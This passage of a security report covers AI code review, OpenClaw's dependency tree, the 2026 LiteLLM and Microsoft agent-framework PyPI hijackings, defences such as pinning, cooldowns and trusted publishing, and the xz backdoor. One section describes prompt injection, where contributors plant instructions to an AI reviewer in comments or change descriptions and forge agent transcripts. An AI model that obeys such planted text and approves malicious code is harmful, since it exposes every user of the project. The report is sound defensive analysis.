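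Real models probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Lbath and colleagues cite a benchmark in which language models wrote three versions of the same program, so that a mistake in one might show up as a disagreement with the others. Reliability improved only 43% as much as it would have with three independent versions. That experiment tested how models write code, so it is only indirect evidence about how they review it. AISLE's results on curl suggest that different systems notice different things, which is a reason to review code with a different model from the one that wrote it.

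AI reviewers make other mistakes. On a benchmark of fixes for published vulnerabilities, an AI judge agreed with a careful human reader in 85% of cases. If that rate held for ordinary changes, an AI judge reviewing 500 a day would disagree with the human on 75 of them.

### Knowing what the code is for

Recognizing many flaws requires knowing what the developers intended. In most programs, running commands without approval by default would be a critical vulnerability. OpenClaw's maintainers chose that default, so a model that reports it as a flaw only adds another report to sort through.

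Knowing the developers' intentions can also mislead a reviewer when those intentions are wrong. If an AI reviewer had taken OpenClaw's old Telegram test as a description of correct behavior, it would have had good reason to approve code that admitted people by username.

Josh Lehman, an OpenClaw maintainer, told GitHub that agents can do almost anything, "but you still have to know what to ask them to do." Projects can help by writing down whom the program trusts and what it must never allow, as OpenClaw has done in its published trust model. Patch the Planet begins with a conversation about a project's past reviews and the parts that have had little attention.

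### Attempts to mislead the reviewer

An AI reviewer reads text that the contributor wrote, including code comments and the description of the change. A malicious contributor may put instructions to the reviewer in that text, which is another case of prompt injection. An attacker could also edit or invent the agent transcripts that OpenClaw's maintainers ask for. Pattern scanners such as Semgrep don't follow instructions in the code they scan, but an attacker can still write malicious code that their rules don't detect.

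Lbath and colleagues describe a related case in which text planted in a computer's logs misled a model sorting security alerts. The danger depends on what the AI reviewer is allowed to do. If it can approve a change by itself, fooling it is enough to get malicious code merged. When it can only raise objections and a person still examines every change, an attacker who fools it is no better off than if the project had no AI reviewer, provided the person doesn't read less carefully because the AI found nothing.

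### Attackers with the same tools

Anyone can use a model to search open-source code for vulnerabilities, including people who don't intend to report what they find. Keeping the strongest models private delays these people only briefly. The downloadable model GLM 5.3 came out four months after Anthropic gave its partners access to Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's comparison, which Lbath and colleagues cite, GLM 5.3 built complete attacks in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos.

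Fixes can also help attackers. Mythos has turned published browser patches into working attacks within hours. OpenClaw's repository is public, so an attacker can study a fix as soon as the maintainers merge it, but owners remain exposed until they install the new version. An owner who updates monthly could be exposed for weeks.

Secrecy also protects an unfixed flaw less than it used to. By one estimate from 2017, other people rediscovered only about 5.7% of privately held vulnerabilities each year. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP within six weeks, and someone was trying to exploit it before the agreed publication date. Stenberg assumes that if curl hadn't asked Anthropic for its 45 findings, other people with similar tools would have found them.

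Public records don't yet show faster attacks. In every year since 2022, flaws that CISA added to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities within 90 days of publication were typically added after two to five days. Lbath and colleagues can't tell whether this is because defenders are keeping up or because attackers haven't yet used these tools on a large scale.

Attackers have less sorting to do because they need only one working flaw and can ignore the rest, while maintainers have to consider every report. But maintainers know what their code is meant to do, and they can scan a change before releasing it. Lbath and colleagues found that three software vendors shipped many times more fixes than before once they scanned their own code. OpenClaw's maintainers would probably gain more from checking each change thoroughly before merging it than from getting another few hundred reports afterwards.

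## How dependencies multiply the code that must be trusted

Reviewing every change to OpenClaw before merging it would cover only the code in OpenClaw's own repository. When an owner installs the program, npm also downloads several hundred packages that other people wrote. The estimates of half a million lines don't include these packages.

### From 70 packages to 645

A project lists its direct dependencies in a file called a manifest, and each of those packages has a manifest of its own. The installer downloads the packages on the project's list, then the ones on their lists, and so on until it finds no new ones. If a program has 10 direct dependencies, each of which needs three packages that each need two more, the installer downloads 100 packages, although the developers chose only 10. In practice, many packages share dependencies, which lowers the total, but the chains of dependencies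 can also be much longer, which raises it.

In his February post, Cohen wrote that OpenClaw had over 70 dependencies. He almost certainly meant direct ones, because version 2026.2.26, from the same week, installed 645 packages, according to OpenClaw's *Release performance sweep*. VentureBeat reported that Cohen had found "hundreds of dependencies", which fits the total including indirect dependencies. By June, the tracking service DepScope listed 55 direct dependencies for OpenClaw.

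The maintainers counted packages by installing each release from scratch and listing every distinct package and version. OpenClaw's version numbers roughly follow the calendar.

| OpenClaw version | Packages installed | Approximate size on disk |
|---|---|---|
| 2026.1.30 | 605 | 440 MB |
| 2026.2.26 | 645 | 580 MB |
| 2026.3.31 | 438 | 580 MB |
| 2026.4.29 | 392 | 340 MB |
| 2026.5.22 | 401 | 1,020 MB |
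| 2026.5.28 | 300 | 360 MB |

The number of packages is a poor guide to the amount of code. During March, the number of packages in an OpenClaw installation fell by a third, but the installation stayed the same size because OpenClaw's own package grew from 83 to 183 MB. A project can also lower its count by copying another package's code into its own, which leaves its users trusting just as much code. Size on disk can mislead too. The 2026.5.22 release included 12 versions of a graphics package for different kinds of computer, and any one owner could never use most of those versions.

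### The same access for every package

OpenClaw's direct dependencies include Chalk, which colors text in a terminal window. Chalk doesn't need to open the owner's files, but nothing in an ordinary installation would stop it from reading saved passwords and sending them to a stranger. The operating system sets access rights for a running program as a whole, and packages normally run inside the program that loads them. Chalk therefore has the same rights as the code that checks permissions, and so does a package five levels down the dependency tree that no OpenClaw developer has heard of.

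This is true of most software, but in a personal agent a malicious package could also read the keys to the owner's chat accounts and model provider from memory. Running the agent in a container limits the damage to what the container holds, which usually includes at least some of those keys.

OpenClaw's documentation calls the dependency count a security metric because each package adds maintainers, updates and install-time behavior that the owner has to trust.

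### How large the trees are elsewhere

*Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019), the best-known study of npm's dependency trees, found that installing an average npm package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. It also found that malicious code could have reached most npm packages through a very small number of maintainer accounts, and that the problem was growing. OpenClaw's 300 packages are nearly four times the average, but the comparison is a little unfair because the average includes many small helper packages and OpenClaw is a complete application.

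*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) measures the code in a stack of 48 open-source projects that a company might use to collect data, train a model and serve it to users. The researchers used a language model to suggest candidates for each job and kept only those with documented production use. They chose a specific version of each project, resolved its dependencies with standard package managers, and counted lines of code, excluding blank lines, comments, and generated or copied-in files.

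The 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, an average of about 97 each, and these resolve to 11,508 packages. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code, and the packages add another 309 million, nearly four for every line in the projects. One person reading 300 lines an hour, four hours a day, 220 days a year, would need about 1,170 years to read the added code.

A personal agent on a laptop uses only a small part of such a stack. Shared infrastructure, such as software for running containers and monitoring servers, makes up 51 million of the 82.6 million lines, and OpenClaw users install little of it. The ratio of nearly four to one may not hold for OpenClaw either, since npm packages can be tiny. For the stack itself, the total is probably too low, because it excludes the indirect dependencies of C and C++ projects and anything a program needs only while running, such as the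 Linux kernel.

Agent frameworks also tend to rely on the same packages. *ADK Arena* (2026) examined 51 frameworks and found that 38 require Pydantic, which checks the structure of data, and 24 require OpenAI's package for calling its models. Fourteen depend in some way on another framework, LangChain. Some frameworks use packages that their manifests don't list, so a count based on manifests would miss those dependencies.

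### The chance that one package is compromised

Suppose an attacker manages to compromise any given package in a year with probability q. If the packages are independent, the chance that at least one of N packages is compromised during the year is

1 − (1 − q)^N

| Packages | q = 0.01% | q = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.7% | 7% |
| 300 | 3% | 26% |
| 645 | 6% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% |

The formula gives a 48% risk for the 645 packages that owners were installing. Mistaking Cohen's figure of 70 for the whole tree would lower the estimate to 7%. By the same formula, OpenClaw's maintainers cut the risk almost in half by reducing the tree to 300 packages.

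The values of q are guesses. If q is 0.1%, attackers would compromise about 12 of the 11,508 packages in Cesarano and Monperrus's stack every year. The result also differs from an owner's chance of harm, because a malicious release may be available for only a few hours, and an owner who installs nothing in that time never receives it.

Packages aren't independent either, since one person often maintains several. Suppose 100 people each maintain three of OpenClaw's 300 packages, and each person's account has a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year. The chance that the agent's owner is affected that year is then about 10%, down from 26% with independent packages. But each theft compromises three packages, so the expected number of compromised packages is the same. Frameworks also share packages, so a malicious release of Pydantic could reach users of 38 frameworks at once. That reach makes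 Pydantic a more attractive target than a package with a few dozen users.

The formula also gives every package the same risk. If 299 packages each have a risk of 0.01% and one neglected package has a risk of 5%, the total risk is about 8%. Removing 200 of the safer packages would lower it only to 6%, while removing the neglected one would lower it to 3%. Maintainers who want a safer tree therefore need to know which packages are badly run, and they can't learn that from the number of packages.

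Taken literally, the formula implies that a project should have no dependencies. OpenClaw's developers would then have to write their own encryption, PDF reader and browser controls, and there is little reason to expect their versions to be safer, since outsiders found hundreds of flaws in the code they did write. Their encryption code would also start without the years of specialist attention that well-known libraries have had, as OpenSSL has since Heartbleed.

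Replacing a ten-line helper package is much more worthwhile, and coding agents have made it easy. *Agentic Dependency Transformations* (2026) studied how one agent changed the way the web framework Flask uses outside packages, including by writing local replacements. But a team that replaces a package must also maintain the replacement. The team no longer gets fixes to the original automatically, and warnings about the original no longer match anything it has installed.

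### Inherited flaws

A program also inherits the honest mistakes in its dependencies. Zimmermann and colleagues found that up to 40% of npm packages relied on code with at least one publicly known vulnerability. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) examined 52 open-source language models and found that about three-quarters listed a vulnerable dependency in their configuration.

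AI-written changes may be adding to this problem. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) compared the package versions that AI agents and people added or updated in pull requests. Of the agents' 37,574 choices, 2.5% had a vulnerability that was already public at the time, compared with 1.6% of 40,110 human choices. The agents' vulnerable choices were also harder to fix. For 37% of them, the nearest fixed release was a new major version, which may break the code that uses it, compared with 13% for people. Agents and people may have worked on different kinds of tasks, so these gaps don't prove that agents choose less carefully. A project could catch most of the vulnerable choices by checking each new version against a public vulnerability database.

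Many inherited flaws do no harm because the program never runs the faulty code. Programmers call code reachable if the program can run it. Suppose a package for ZIP files has a flaw in the function that opens archives. An agent that only creates archives never calls that function, so the flaw can't hurt the agent's owner. If the agent opens archives, an attacker still has to get a malicious one to it. An email attachment may be enough to reach a personal agent, so a flaw that is harmless in a backup program could be serious in the agent.

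The kind of flaw matters as well. Denial of service, where an attacker makes a program crash or hang, was the most common kind in the study of language models, at 32.5%. Such an attack could shut down a company's service for thousands of customers, but the owner of a personal agent can usually restart it.

Log4Shell, a flaw found in 2021 in the Java logging package Log4j, was serious because attackers could easily trigger it. Logging a certain piece of text could make a program run an attacker's code, and programs routinely log text from strangers. The flaw exposed millions of people who had never heard of Log4j.

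In a program like OpenClaw, it is difficult to work out whether outside input can reach a faulty function in a dependency. A tool has to trace every possible route through OpenClaw's code and then through the packages. CodeQL already timed out on some queries of OpenClaw's own code, and including the dependencies would give it much more to trace. JavaScript programs can also choose which function to call at runtime, so a tool may miss a route that exists.

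Simpler tools only compare the names and versions of installed packages with published advisories. They raise alarms about code that never runs, and they can miss a faulty copy of one package embedded in another. OpenClaw's *Dependency locking*, a guide for the people who prepare its releases, describes one such copy. OpenClaw uses a package called tar to handle archives, and the maintainers had patched minizlib, a compression package that tar depends on. But tar also contained a copy of minizlib that would have stayed unpatched, so they had to change tar as well.

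Malicious code in a package can run even if the agent never calls any of the package's functions. The package's author can include a script that runs during installation, if the owner's settings allow it, or code that runs as soon as the program loads the package.

OpenClaw's release policy stops publication if the project's checks find known malware in any dependency they cover. A known vulnerability of any severity produces only a warning, and the maintainers update the package after the release. Releasing with a warning is reasonable when the faulty code is unreachable, or when waiting would delay more important fixes. But the policy makes no exception for a critical flaw that attackers can reach, so owners depend on a maintainer noticing the warning and acting on it.

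### How OpenClaw reduced its core

In March 2026 attackers compromised Axios, a popular npm package for making web requests. OpenClaw did not depend on it directly, but Steinberger wrote on the OpenClaw blog that incidents like this had made the danger feel much less theoretical. He worried about the structure of the dependency tree, with "packages pulling packages pulling packages" and scripts running at installation.

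The maintainers began moving chat services, model providers and other optional features out of the core and into separately installed plug-ins. The move caused problems at first. In late April, when only some plug-ins had moved out of the main package, OpenClaw tried to repair missing dependencies every time it started, and some installations got stuck in a loop. In the maintainers' test, the first reply after starting took 94 seconds in version 2026.4.29, up from about 10 seconds in mid-April. Many users went back to older versions, which would also have removed any security fixes they had received since. Steinberger apologized and admitted that too much of the release and review work still depended on him.

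The next release, in early May, cut the delay to four seconds. Version 2026.5.12 then moved Slack, WhatsApp, Matrix and several model services out of the core, and OpenClaw announced in a post about the cleanup that a new installation had 300 packages by the end of the month. Moving these plug-ins out accounts for only part of the reduction. Of the 345 packages that disappeared after February, 207 were gone by the end of March, before the troubled April releases. Ten days after the May split, the dependency tree was slightly larger than it had been in April.

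How much an owner gains depends on what they use. Someone who only uses Telegram no longer has to trust the packages behind WhatsApp. But under OpenClaw's *Plugin dependency resolution* rules, each plug-in brings its own dependencies, so anyone who installs the WhatsApp plug-in still has those packages on their machine, even though they no longer count toward the 300. According to an advisory in the GitLab database, OpenClaw's security model treats installed plug-ins as trusted. *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026) describes a compromised OpenClaw memory plug-in that stole developers' passwords and keys.

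"We went through our dependencies with a fine-tooth comb," Vincent Koc told GitHub. He said the team had reduced the core dependencies and built relationships with the maintainers of the packages it kept. Steinberger said that many companies just keep their own modified copy of a package and contribute nothing back. In the formula, removing packages lowers N, while helping an overworked maintainer may lower q for everyone who uses the package. A team can realistically do this for 55 direct dependencies but probably not for the hundreds underneath them.

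A smaller tree can still change between the maintainers' review and the owner's installation. A manifest often accepts a range of versions, so npm may choose a newer release than the one the maintainers tested. A lockfile prevents this by pinning every package in the tree, including transitive dependencies, to an exact version. From version 2026.5.22, OpenClaw's npm package included a type of lockfile that npm calls a shrinkwrap. OpenClaw's *npm shrinkwrap* page warned that this was "not a sandbox", since if a locked version is bad, everyone who installs the package gets it.

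Version 12 of npm dropped support for shrinkwrap files, and OpenClaw stopped publishing them. Most of its plug-ins now include copies of their dependencies, but npm again works out the main program's dependency tree on the owner's machine. The maintainers still keep a lockfile in the repository and review changes to it, but it doesn't control what npm installs for an owner. A malicious release of a transitive dependency can therefore reach a new owner without any change to OpenClaw's repository.

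## Hijacked packages in agent software

An attacker who can publish releases of a popular package can bypass the project's code review. In 2026, attackers gained this ability with two packages that developers use to build AI agents, LiteLLM in March and Microsoft's agent-framework in November. Each time, they uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI under the package's real name, and people who installed the newest version received malware.

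### From a vulnerability scanner to LiteLLM

LiteLLM lets a program call language models from many companies through one interface. Developers and automated systems install it 15 to 20 million times a week, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). Some install it only because another package they use depends on it. Programs that use LiteLLM often hold keys to several paid model services, which makes the package attractive to thieves.

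The attack began in another project, Aqua Security's Trivy, which scans software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it in their build pipelines, the automated jobs that test, package and publish their code. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign back to 19 March, when attackers used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on a component that runs Trivy in GitHub's build system, so projects that specified an older version by its label received malicious code. That code searched the pipeline's memory and files for passwords and access tokens and sent them to the attackers.

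Over the next four days, the attackers used stolen credentials to reach more projects. A self-spreading program took npm publishing tokens from infected machines, identified which packages each token could update, and released malicious versions of at least 47 packages. On 23 March, the attackers altered tools from a second security company, Checkmarx.

LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy as a security check. PyPI reports that this exposed an API token, which works like a password for uploading releases. In its *Security Update* (2026), the LiteLLM team said it believed that the compromise had started with Trivy and that someone might have taken over a maintainer's PyPI account. The attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 soon afterwards.

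Both versions contained the same malware. In 1.82.7 it ran only when a program loaded one part of LiteLLM, but in 1.82.8 it ran whenever Python started, even if nothing on the machine used LiteLLM. It collected cloud credentials, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys for logging in to other computers. It also installed a second program that kept checking for more software to download and run. If the malware found a way into a cluster of servers, it tried to spread to all of them. Removing LiteLLM therefore didn't end the attack, and Datadog advised victims to replace every credential the malware could have reached and rebuild critical systems.

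FutureSearch, the company that published *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), was the first to report the attack to PyPI. The attackers had reportedly made a mistake in 1.82.8 that caused the malware to keep starting new copies of itself until the machine crashed, which made it much easier to notice. Someone then used the owner's account to close the public GitHub discussion where users were trying to warn each other, marking it "not planned", and hundreds of bots filled it with spam. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers probably controlled the author's accounts.

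### Conflicting exposure times

Published accounts differ on how long the malicious LiteLLM releases were available. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), the project founders' written version of a public meeting, repeats the team's figure of 40 minutes. An alert from NHS Digital, part of England's health service, puts the end of availability almost three hours after the first upload.

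| Source | What happened | Time after 10:39 UTC |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | PyPI quarantined the releases | about 40 minutes |
| PyPI | PyPI quarantined the releases | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| NHS Digital | PyPI quarantined the releases | 2 hours 59 minutes |
| Dholakia and Jaff | PyPI and the team had deleted the releases | 5 hours 21 minutes |

PyPI's figure is the most reliable because PyPI imposed the quarantine, which stops people from installing a release while staff investigate it. The 40-minute figure also conflicts with PyPI's timeline, because it puts the quarantine before PyPI received its first report, 79 minutes after the upload. The difference between PyPI's and NHS Digital's figures is smaller, and part of it would disappear if PyPI had counted from the second upload.

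The LiteLLM team told users to assume they might be affected if they had installed the package at any time before 16:00 UTC, when the deletion was complete. That cutoff is sensible for someone checking a machine, though it overstates how long PyPI distributed the malware.

PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. LiteLLM is usually installed about 1,700 times a minute, or about 258,000 times in 152 minutes, so the malicious versions made up roughly 46% of the expected total. PyPI infers that 40 to 50% of installations didn't pin a version and took the newest one. The number of victims is unknown because one build server may download the same package hundreds of times a day, and a single download can end up on many machines.

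The attack did not affect people who used LiteLLM's official container image, because the image's dependencies were pinned. It also did not affect people who installed LiteLLM from its GitHub repository. Three days later, the same group hijacked a package from the telephone company Telnyx, and the malicious releases stayed available for 3 hours and 42 minutes.

### Two releases in 33 minutes

Microsoft Agent Framework is an open-source toolkit for building agents. The PyPI package agent-framework is a metapackage, which contains almost no code of its own and lets users install the framework's other packages with one command. It has about 190,000 downloads a month.

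On the evening of 17 November, someone uploaded a malicious version 1.26.1. The timings below come from *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026) by SafeDep, a company that makes tools for blocking malicious packages, and from *agent-framework auf PyPI kompromittiert* (Cornelißen, 2026), which relays the security company StepSecurity's record of PyPI's response.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Source |
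|---|---|---|
| 20:35 | The attacker uploads 1.26.1 | SafeDep |
| 20:57 | SafeDep's scanner flags it | SafeDep |
| 21:06 | PyPI quarantines it | Cornelißen |
| 21:08 | The attacker uploads 1.26.2 | SafeDep |
| 21:12 | SafeDep's scanner flags it | SafeDep |
| 21:16 | PyPI quarantines it | Cornelißen |

PyPI quarantined the first release, but the attacker could still publish and uploaded a second one two minutes later. The second release contained a slightly expanded version of the same malware under different file names, so anyone searching only for the first set of names would have missed it.

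By these timings, the two versions were available for a total of 39 minutes within a 41-minute period. Other reports give longer periods because they round up or record when someone checked. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* gives about 45 minutes. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, a report from the security company Wiz (Read, 2026), notes that both versions were gone by about 21:30.

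As in LiteLLM 1.82.8, the malware ran whenever Python started. It mainly targeted build servers and Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. It copied passwords and keys from settings, credential files and other running programs, and requested new access tokens from Azure. The second version also requested identity tokens from GitHub's build system. Some of these requests may have failed. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) reports that the software company JFrog found one of the token requests was malformed.

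Agents built on the framework kept working normally because the malicious versions still installed its genuine core. The malware also left a marker to stop itself from starting again in every process it launched, so it didn't cause crashes like those that exposed the LiteLLM malware. Security companies that scan new packages found it.

The attack probably had few victims. At the usual 41,000 downloads a week, the package would have had about 160 downloads in 39 minutes. If half of the installations were unpinned, as with LiteLLM, about 80 of those downloads would have been of the malicious versions. Read found that the free web service the attacker used to collect the stolen data had captured at most 50 submissions, and one infected machine could have sent several of them. But a single build server may hold the credentials for a company's whole cloud account, so even a few victims could suffer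 a lot of damage.

### Who was able to publish

In its 25 November statement, *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update* (Taylor, 2026), Microsoft confirmed that someone had uploaded the two versions without authorization, but it has not explained how the attacker got access.

OpenSourceMalware's *Official Microsoft agent-framework PyPI package compromised* (2026) attributes the uploads to Microsoft's official publisher account. SafeDep points to a second account, created on the day of the attack, that also had permission to publish the package. PyPI doesn't publish the name of the account that uploads a file, so outsiders can't confirm which one was used. Both reports could be partly right, since an attacker with control of the official account could have used it to give the new account access.

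Microsoft took the framework's GitHub repository offline the day after the attack. On 1 December, Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) reported that the company still hadn't given a date for reopening it.

Microsoft had suffered a similar attack in May, when an attacker uploaded three malicious versions of durabletask, a package for its cloud service. The package has over 400,000 downloads a month. SafeDep attributes the malicious releases to a stolen API token. Neither SafeDep nor Read found evidence connecting the two attacks.

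### Code that was never in the repository

LiteLLM's team checked its repository and reported that nobody had added malicious code to the main branch, the official current version of the source. Taylor wrote that the malicious code was in Microsoft's published packages but not in the repository. Read had concluded the same about the main branch on the night of the attack, and found no version 1.26.1 among the repository's labelled releases. StepSecurity also found no release or build matching the malicious durabletask versions.

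Someone who had read every line of these repositories would therefore have found nothing wrong. Cohen's argument is about how much code people can read, but the size of the repository made no difference in these attacks. The file that users of the agent-framework package installed was only 6,681 bytes in its last clean version and 10,402 bytes with the malware. A programmer could have read all of it in minutes, but would have had to open the new package before installing it, which hardly anyone does.

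An owner who has read a short program's source can also install the program from that source, as some of LiteLLM's users did. This protects the owner only from a hijacked copy of that program, because its dependencies usually still come from a registry. NanoClaw has dependencies too.

Another precaution is to compare a package with the source it supposedly came from. After the attack, LiteLLM's team did this for 20 earlier PyPI releases and found that every one matched its commit. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, describes the LiteLLM attack as a case in which the package did not match its source. The comparison is simple when the package contains the same files as the repository, but harder when the build process translates or compresses the code, because the checker has to repeat the build and get an identical result.

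In Trivy's case, the attackers did change the public repository, pointing existing version labels at malicious commits. A reader who followed the labels could have examined those commits, but someone reading only the main branch could have missed them.

### Pinning versions

A project that had already pinned LiteLLM to version 1.82.6 would not have received either malicious release. PyPI recommends a lockfile that also contains a checksum for each package, a short value calculated from the file's contents. If someone replaces the file, the checksum no longer matches and the installer rejects it, which it wouldn't do if the project listed only version numbers.

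Pinning only the package a developer chose can leave its dependencies unpinned. Microsoft advised users who hadn't installed a malicious version to pin agent-framework to 1.26.0, or to pin the exact packages they needed from the framework. Version 1.26.0 pins the framework's core, but SafeDep found that it accepts any release below 2.0 of four other packages, and the account created on the day of the attack could publish all four. Even with agent-framework pinned, a new installation could therefore have included a malicious release of one of them. No such release had appeared when Microsoft issued its statement, but only a lockfile covering the whole dependency tree would have prevented one from being installed.

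The projects that requested a particular version of Trivy's component by its label thought they had pinned it, but a repository's owner can move a label to different code. PyPI advises maintainers to identify such components by commit hash instead, which can't be moved because it is calculated from the commit.

Automatic updates can also undo the protection of pinned versions. Tadros (2026) reports in *Microsoft Agent Framework Was Taken Offline* that update bots began proposing the malicious agent-framework release to projects within six minutes. If a project merged the proposal, its lockfile then listed the malicious version, and later builds could keep installing it from a company's own package store even after PyPI had removed it.

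### Waiting before installing a new release

Installers can refuse any release that is less than a few days old. PyPI calls this a dependency cooldown and gives three days as an example. Every malicious release in these two incidents and in the Telnyx attack was quarantined within four hours, so even a one-day wait would have avoided them all. Waiting gives other people time to find the malware before the owner installs it, though it doesn't lower *q* in the formula for the chance that at least one package is compromised.

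If everybody waited before installing new releases, there might be nobody to notice a hijacked one. That would have mattered in March, when PyPI relied on reports from 13 users, but much less in November, because SafeDep's scanner examined each release soon after it reached PyPI and didn't depend on anyone installing it first. Malware that the scanners miss could still be undetected when the wait ends.

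The bigger drawback of waiting is that it delays security fixes. In late April OpenClaw was publishing about four advisories a day. If each fix had come out with its advisory, an owner who always waited three days would have been running a version with about 13 published flaws. PyPI therefore recommends combining the wait with a vulnerability scan, and the update tools Dependabot and Renovate skip the wait for security fixes by default.

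### What quarantine can do

A quarantine protects everyone who hasn't yet installed a bad release, including people who have taken no precautions. Users create 700 to 800 new projects on PyPI every day, so its staff can't inspect everything and rely on outside researchers. When enough trusted reporters flag a package, PyPI quarantines it automatically.

The automatic system handled the Telnyx releases in March, but took almost two hours after the first report. In November PyPI quarantined the first agent-framework release nine minutes after SafeDep flagged it, and the second after four minutes. That is much faster than in March, but a few cases don't show that PyPI will always be this fast.

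Quarantining a package doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded. Taylor told anyone who had installed an affected version to treat the whole machine as compromised, replace every credential it could access and rebuild it from a clean copy. Going back to the old version wasn't enough. According to KBY Technologies, JFrog found that uninstalling the package with Python's standard tool would run the malware again, because the tool itself starts Python.

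### Publishing credentials that expire

PyPI has required two-factor authentication for publishers since the start of 2024, but automated uploads use a token because no one is there to enter a code. An ordinary API token also stays valid for a long time, so a thief can use it weeks after stealing it.

Trusted publishing replaces the stored token. A project tells the registry which build pipeline may publish its package. When that pipeline runs, the build service confirms the pipeline's identity, and the registry issues a token that expires soon afterwards. LiteLLM and Telnyx adopted trusted publishing after the attacks.

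Short-lived publishing tokens would have made the LiteLLM attack harder, because the pipeline would have had no long-lived PyPI token for the altered Trivy component to steal. But if a pipeline has permission to publish, malicious code inside it can request a new token and use it immediately. The agent-framework malware requested Azure and GitHub tokens this way. The SANS Internet Storm Center cites reports linking identity credentials stolen from projects on 11 May 2026 to the malicious release of a code editor extension a week later. These credentials normally expire well within a week, so the attackers had presumably used them to get longer-lasting access.

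Projects can prevent this by keeping security scans and other outside tools out of the job that publishes packages. LiteLLM's rebuilt pipeline uses isolated environments and separates releases from other work. PyPI also recommends a setting that requires a person to approve each publication. A stolen token alone is then not enough to publish a package, but the approver has to notice when a release is unexpected.

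These measures might not have stopped the agent-framework attack. If the attacker had an account with full publishing rights, they could probably have used it to create a token or authorize another pipeline. Trusted publishing can also have flaws, and a security company reported one in npm's implementation in October 2026.

### Signed records of where a package was built

A build pipeline can attach a signed record, called a provenance attestation, to a package to identify the repository, commit and pipeline that produced it. An installer could use this record to check that a new LiteLLM release came from the project's usual pipeline and reject one that an attacker uploaded from elsewhere.

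Attestation works only if the project signs every release and users check the signatures. Agent-framework's clean version 1.26.0 had no attestation, so users had no reason to be suspicious when 1.26.1 lacked one too. SafeDep points out that users had no cryptographic way to distinguish Microsoft's uploads from the attacker's.

Two less formal clues distinguished the malicious versions. Every release since 1.20.0 had included a ready-to-install file and a source file, but the malicious versions had only the ready-to-install file. The genuine releases had also appeared together with a new version of the framework's core. An attacker who studied the project could have copied both patterns, but forging a signed record would be much harder without access to the pipeline.

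An attacker with access to the pipeline doesn't need to forge anything. When the attackers tagged a malicious version of Trivy, the project's normal release process built it and published it through the official channels. A provenance record for that release could have been accurate even though the software was malicious.

A valid provenance record makes reading the repository worthwhile again, because it links the package to a specific commit that people can examine. But an attacker who gets a malicious change past the project's reviewers will receive a genuine signature for it.

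## Attacks through contributors and project automation

Some attackers go through a project's process for accepting and building changes. They may earn the maintainers' trust as contributors, or send hostile text to one of the maintainers' automated tools. The people who hijacked LiteLLM and Microsoft's agent-framework, by contrast, never had to get a change past a reviewer.

### The helper who took over xz

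The best-known case is the backdoor in XZ Utils, or xz, a library and set of tools for compressing files. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), nearly 30,000 packages for the Debian and Ubuntu versions of Linux used xz. Lasse Collin had maintained it for over a decade, mostly alone, and called it "an unpaid hobby project".

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates the first contribution from someone using the name Jia Tan, a harmless settings file, to 29 October 2021. Useful patches followed. In spring 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complained on the mailing list that Collin, the maintainer, worked too slowly. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Ens said he was sorry to hear it and suggested that Collin hand over part of the project. Many of the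 email addresses used in this campaign appear nowhere else on the internet, not even in leaked databases, so they were probably fake.

By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could add code to xz directly. In March 2023, Jia Tan published a release and arranged to receive the reports from Google's automated bug-finding service. Jia Tan added the backdoor on 23 February 2024, almost two years and four months after submitting the first patch.

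Jia Tan hid most of the backdoor's malicious code in compressed test files, in a folder that normally held files unreadable as source code. The script that unpacked it was only in the release archive, the bundle of files from which Linux distributions build their packages. Such archives often contain a few build files that aren't in the repository. When certain distributions built xz, the script inserted the malicious code into the xz library. OpenSSH, the program people use to log in to servers remotely, doesn't need xz, but several distributions had modified it in a way that loaded the library. Anyone with the attacker's secret key could then run commands on an affected server without logging in.

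The attacker who backdoored xz had permission to change its repository from 2022, according to Przymus and Durieux (2025) in *Wolves in the Repository*. The attacker committed test files containing malicious code to the repository, and Freund (2024) identifies the commit in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. Przymus and Durieux write that the attacker did not push malicious code to the repository, but this is true only of the script that unpacked the code from the test files.

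Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins were using a lot of processing time. In his measurements, a failed login took about 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 without it. He announced the backdoor on 29 March 2024, five weeks after the first infected release. By then it had reached mostly test versions of Linux.

### What the many eyes saw

Raymond's original claim, that users find problems, fits this case, since Freund found the backdoor by running xz, not by reading its code. Other users had seen symptoms too, including Red Hat's testers, who were getting memory errors from the library by 4 March. Openness also helped Freund explain what he had found, since he could compare the release archive with the public repository and see that a line had been added.

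The xz case does not support the stronger claim that people will find malicious code by reading it. The test files were unreadable, and the script was in an archive that few people inspected. The project was still small enough for a person to follow. Przymus and Durieux, whose data on xz cover only 1,020 commits, describe a quiet project with one developer and around ten active people in its chat channel.

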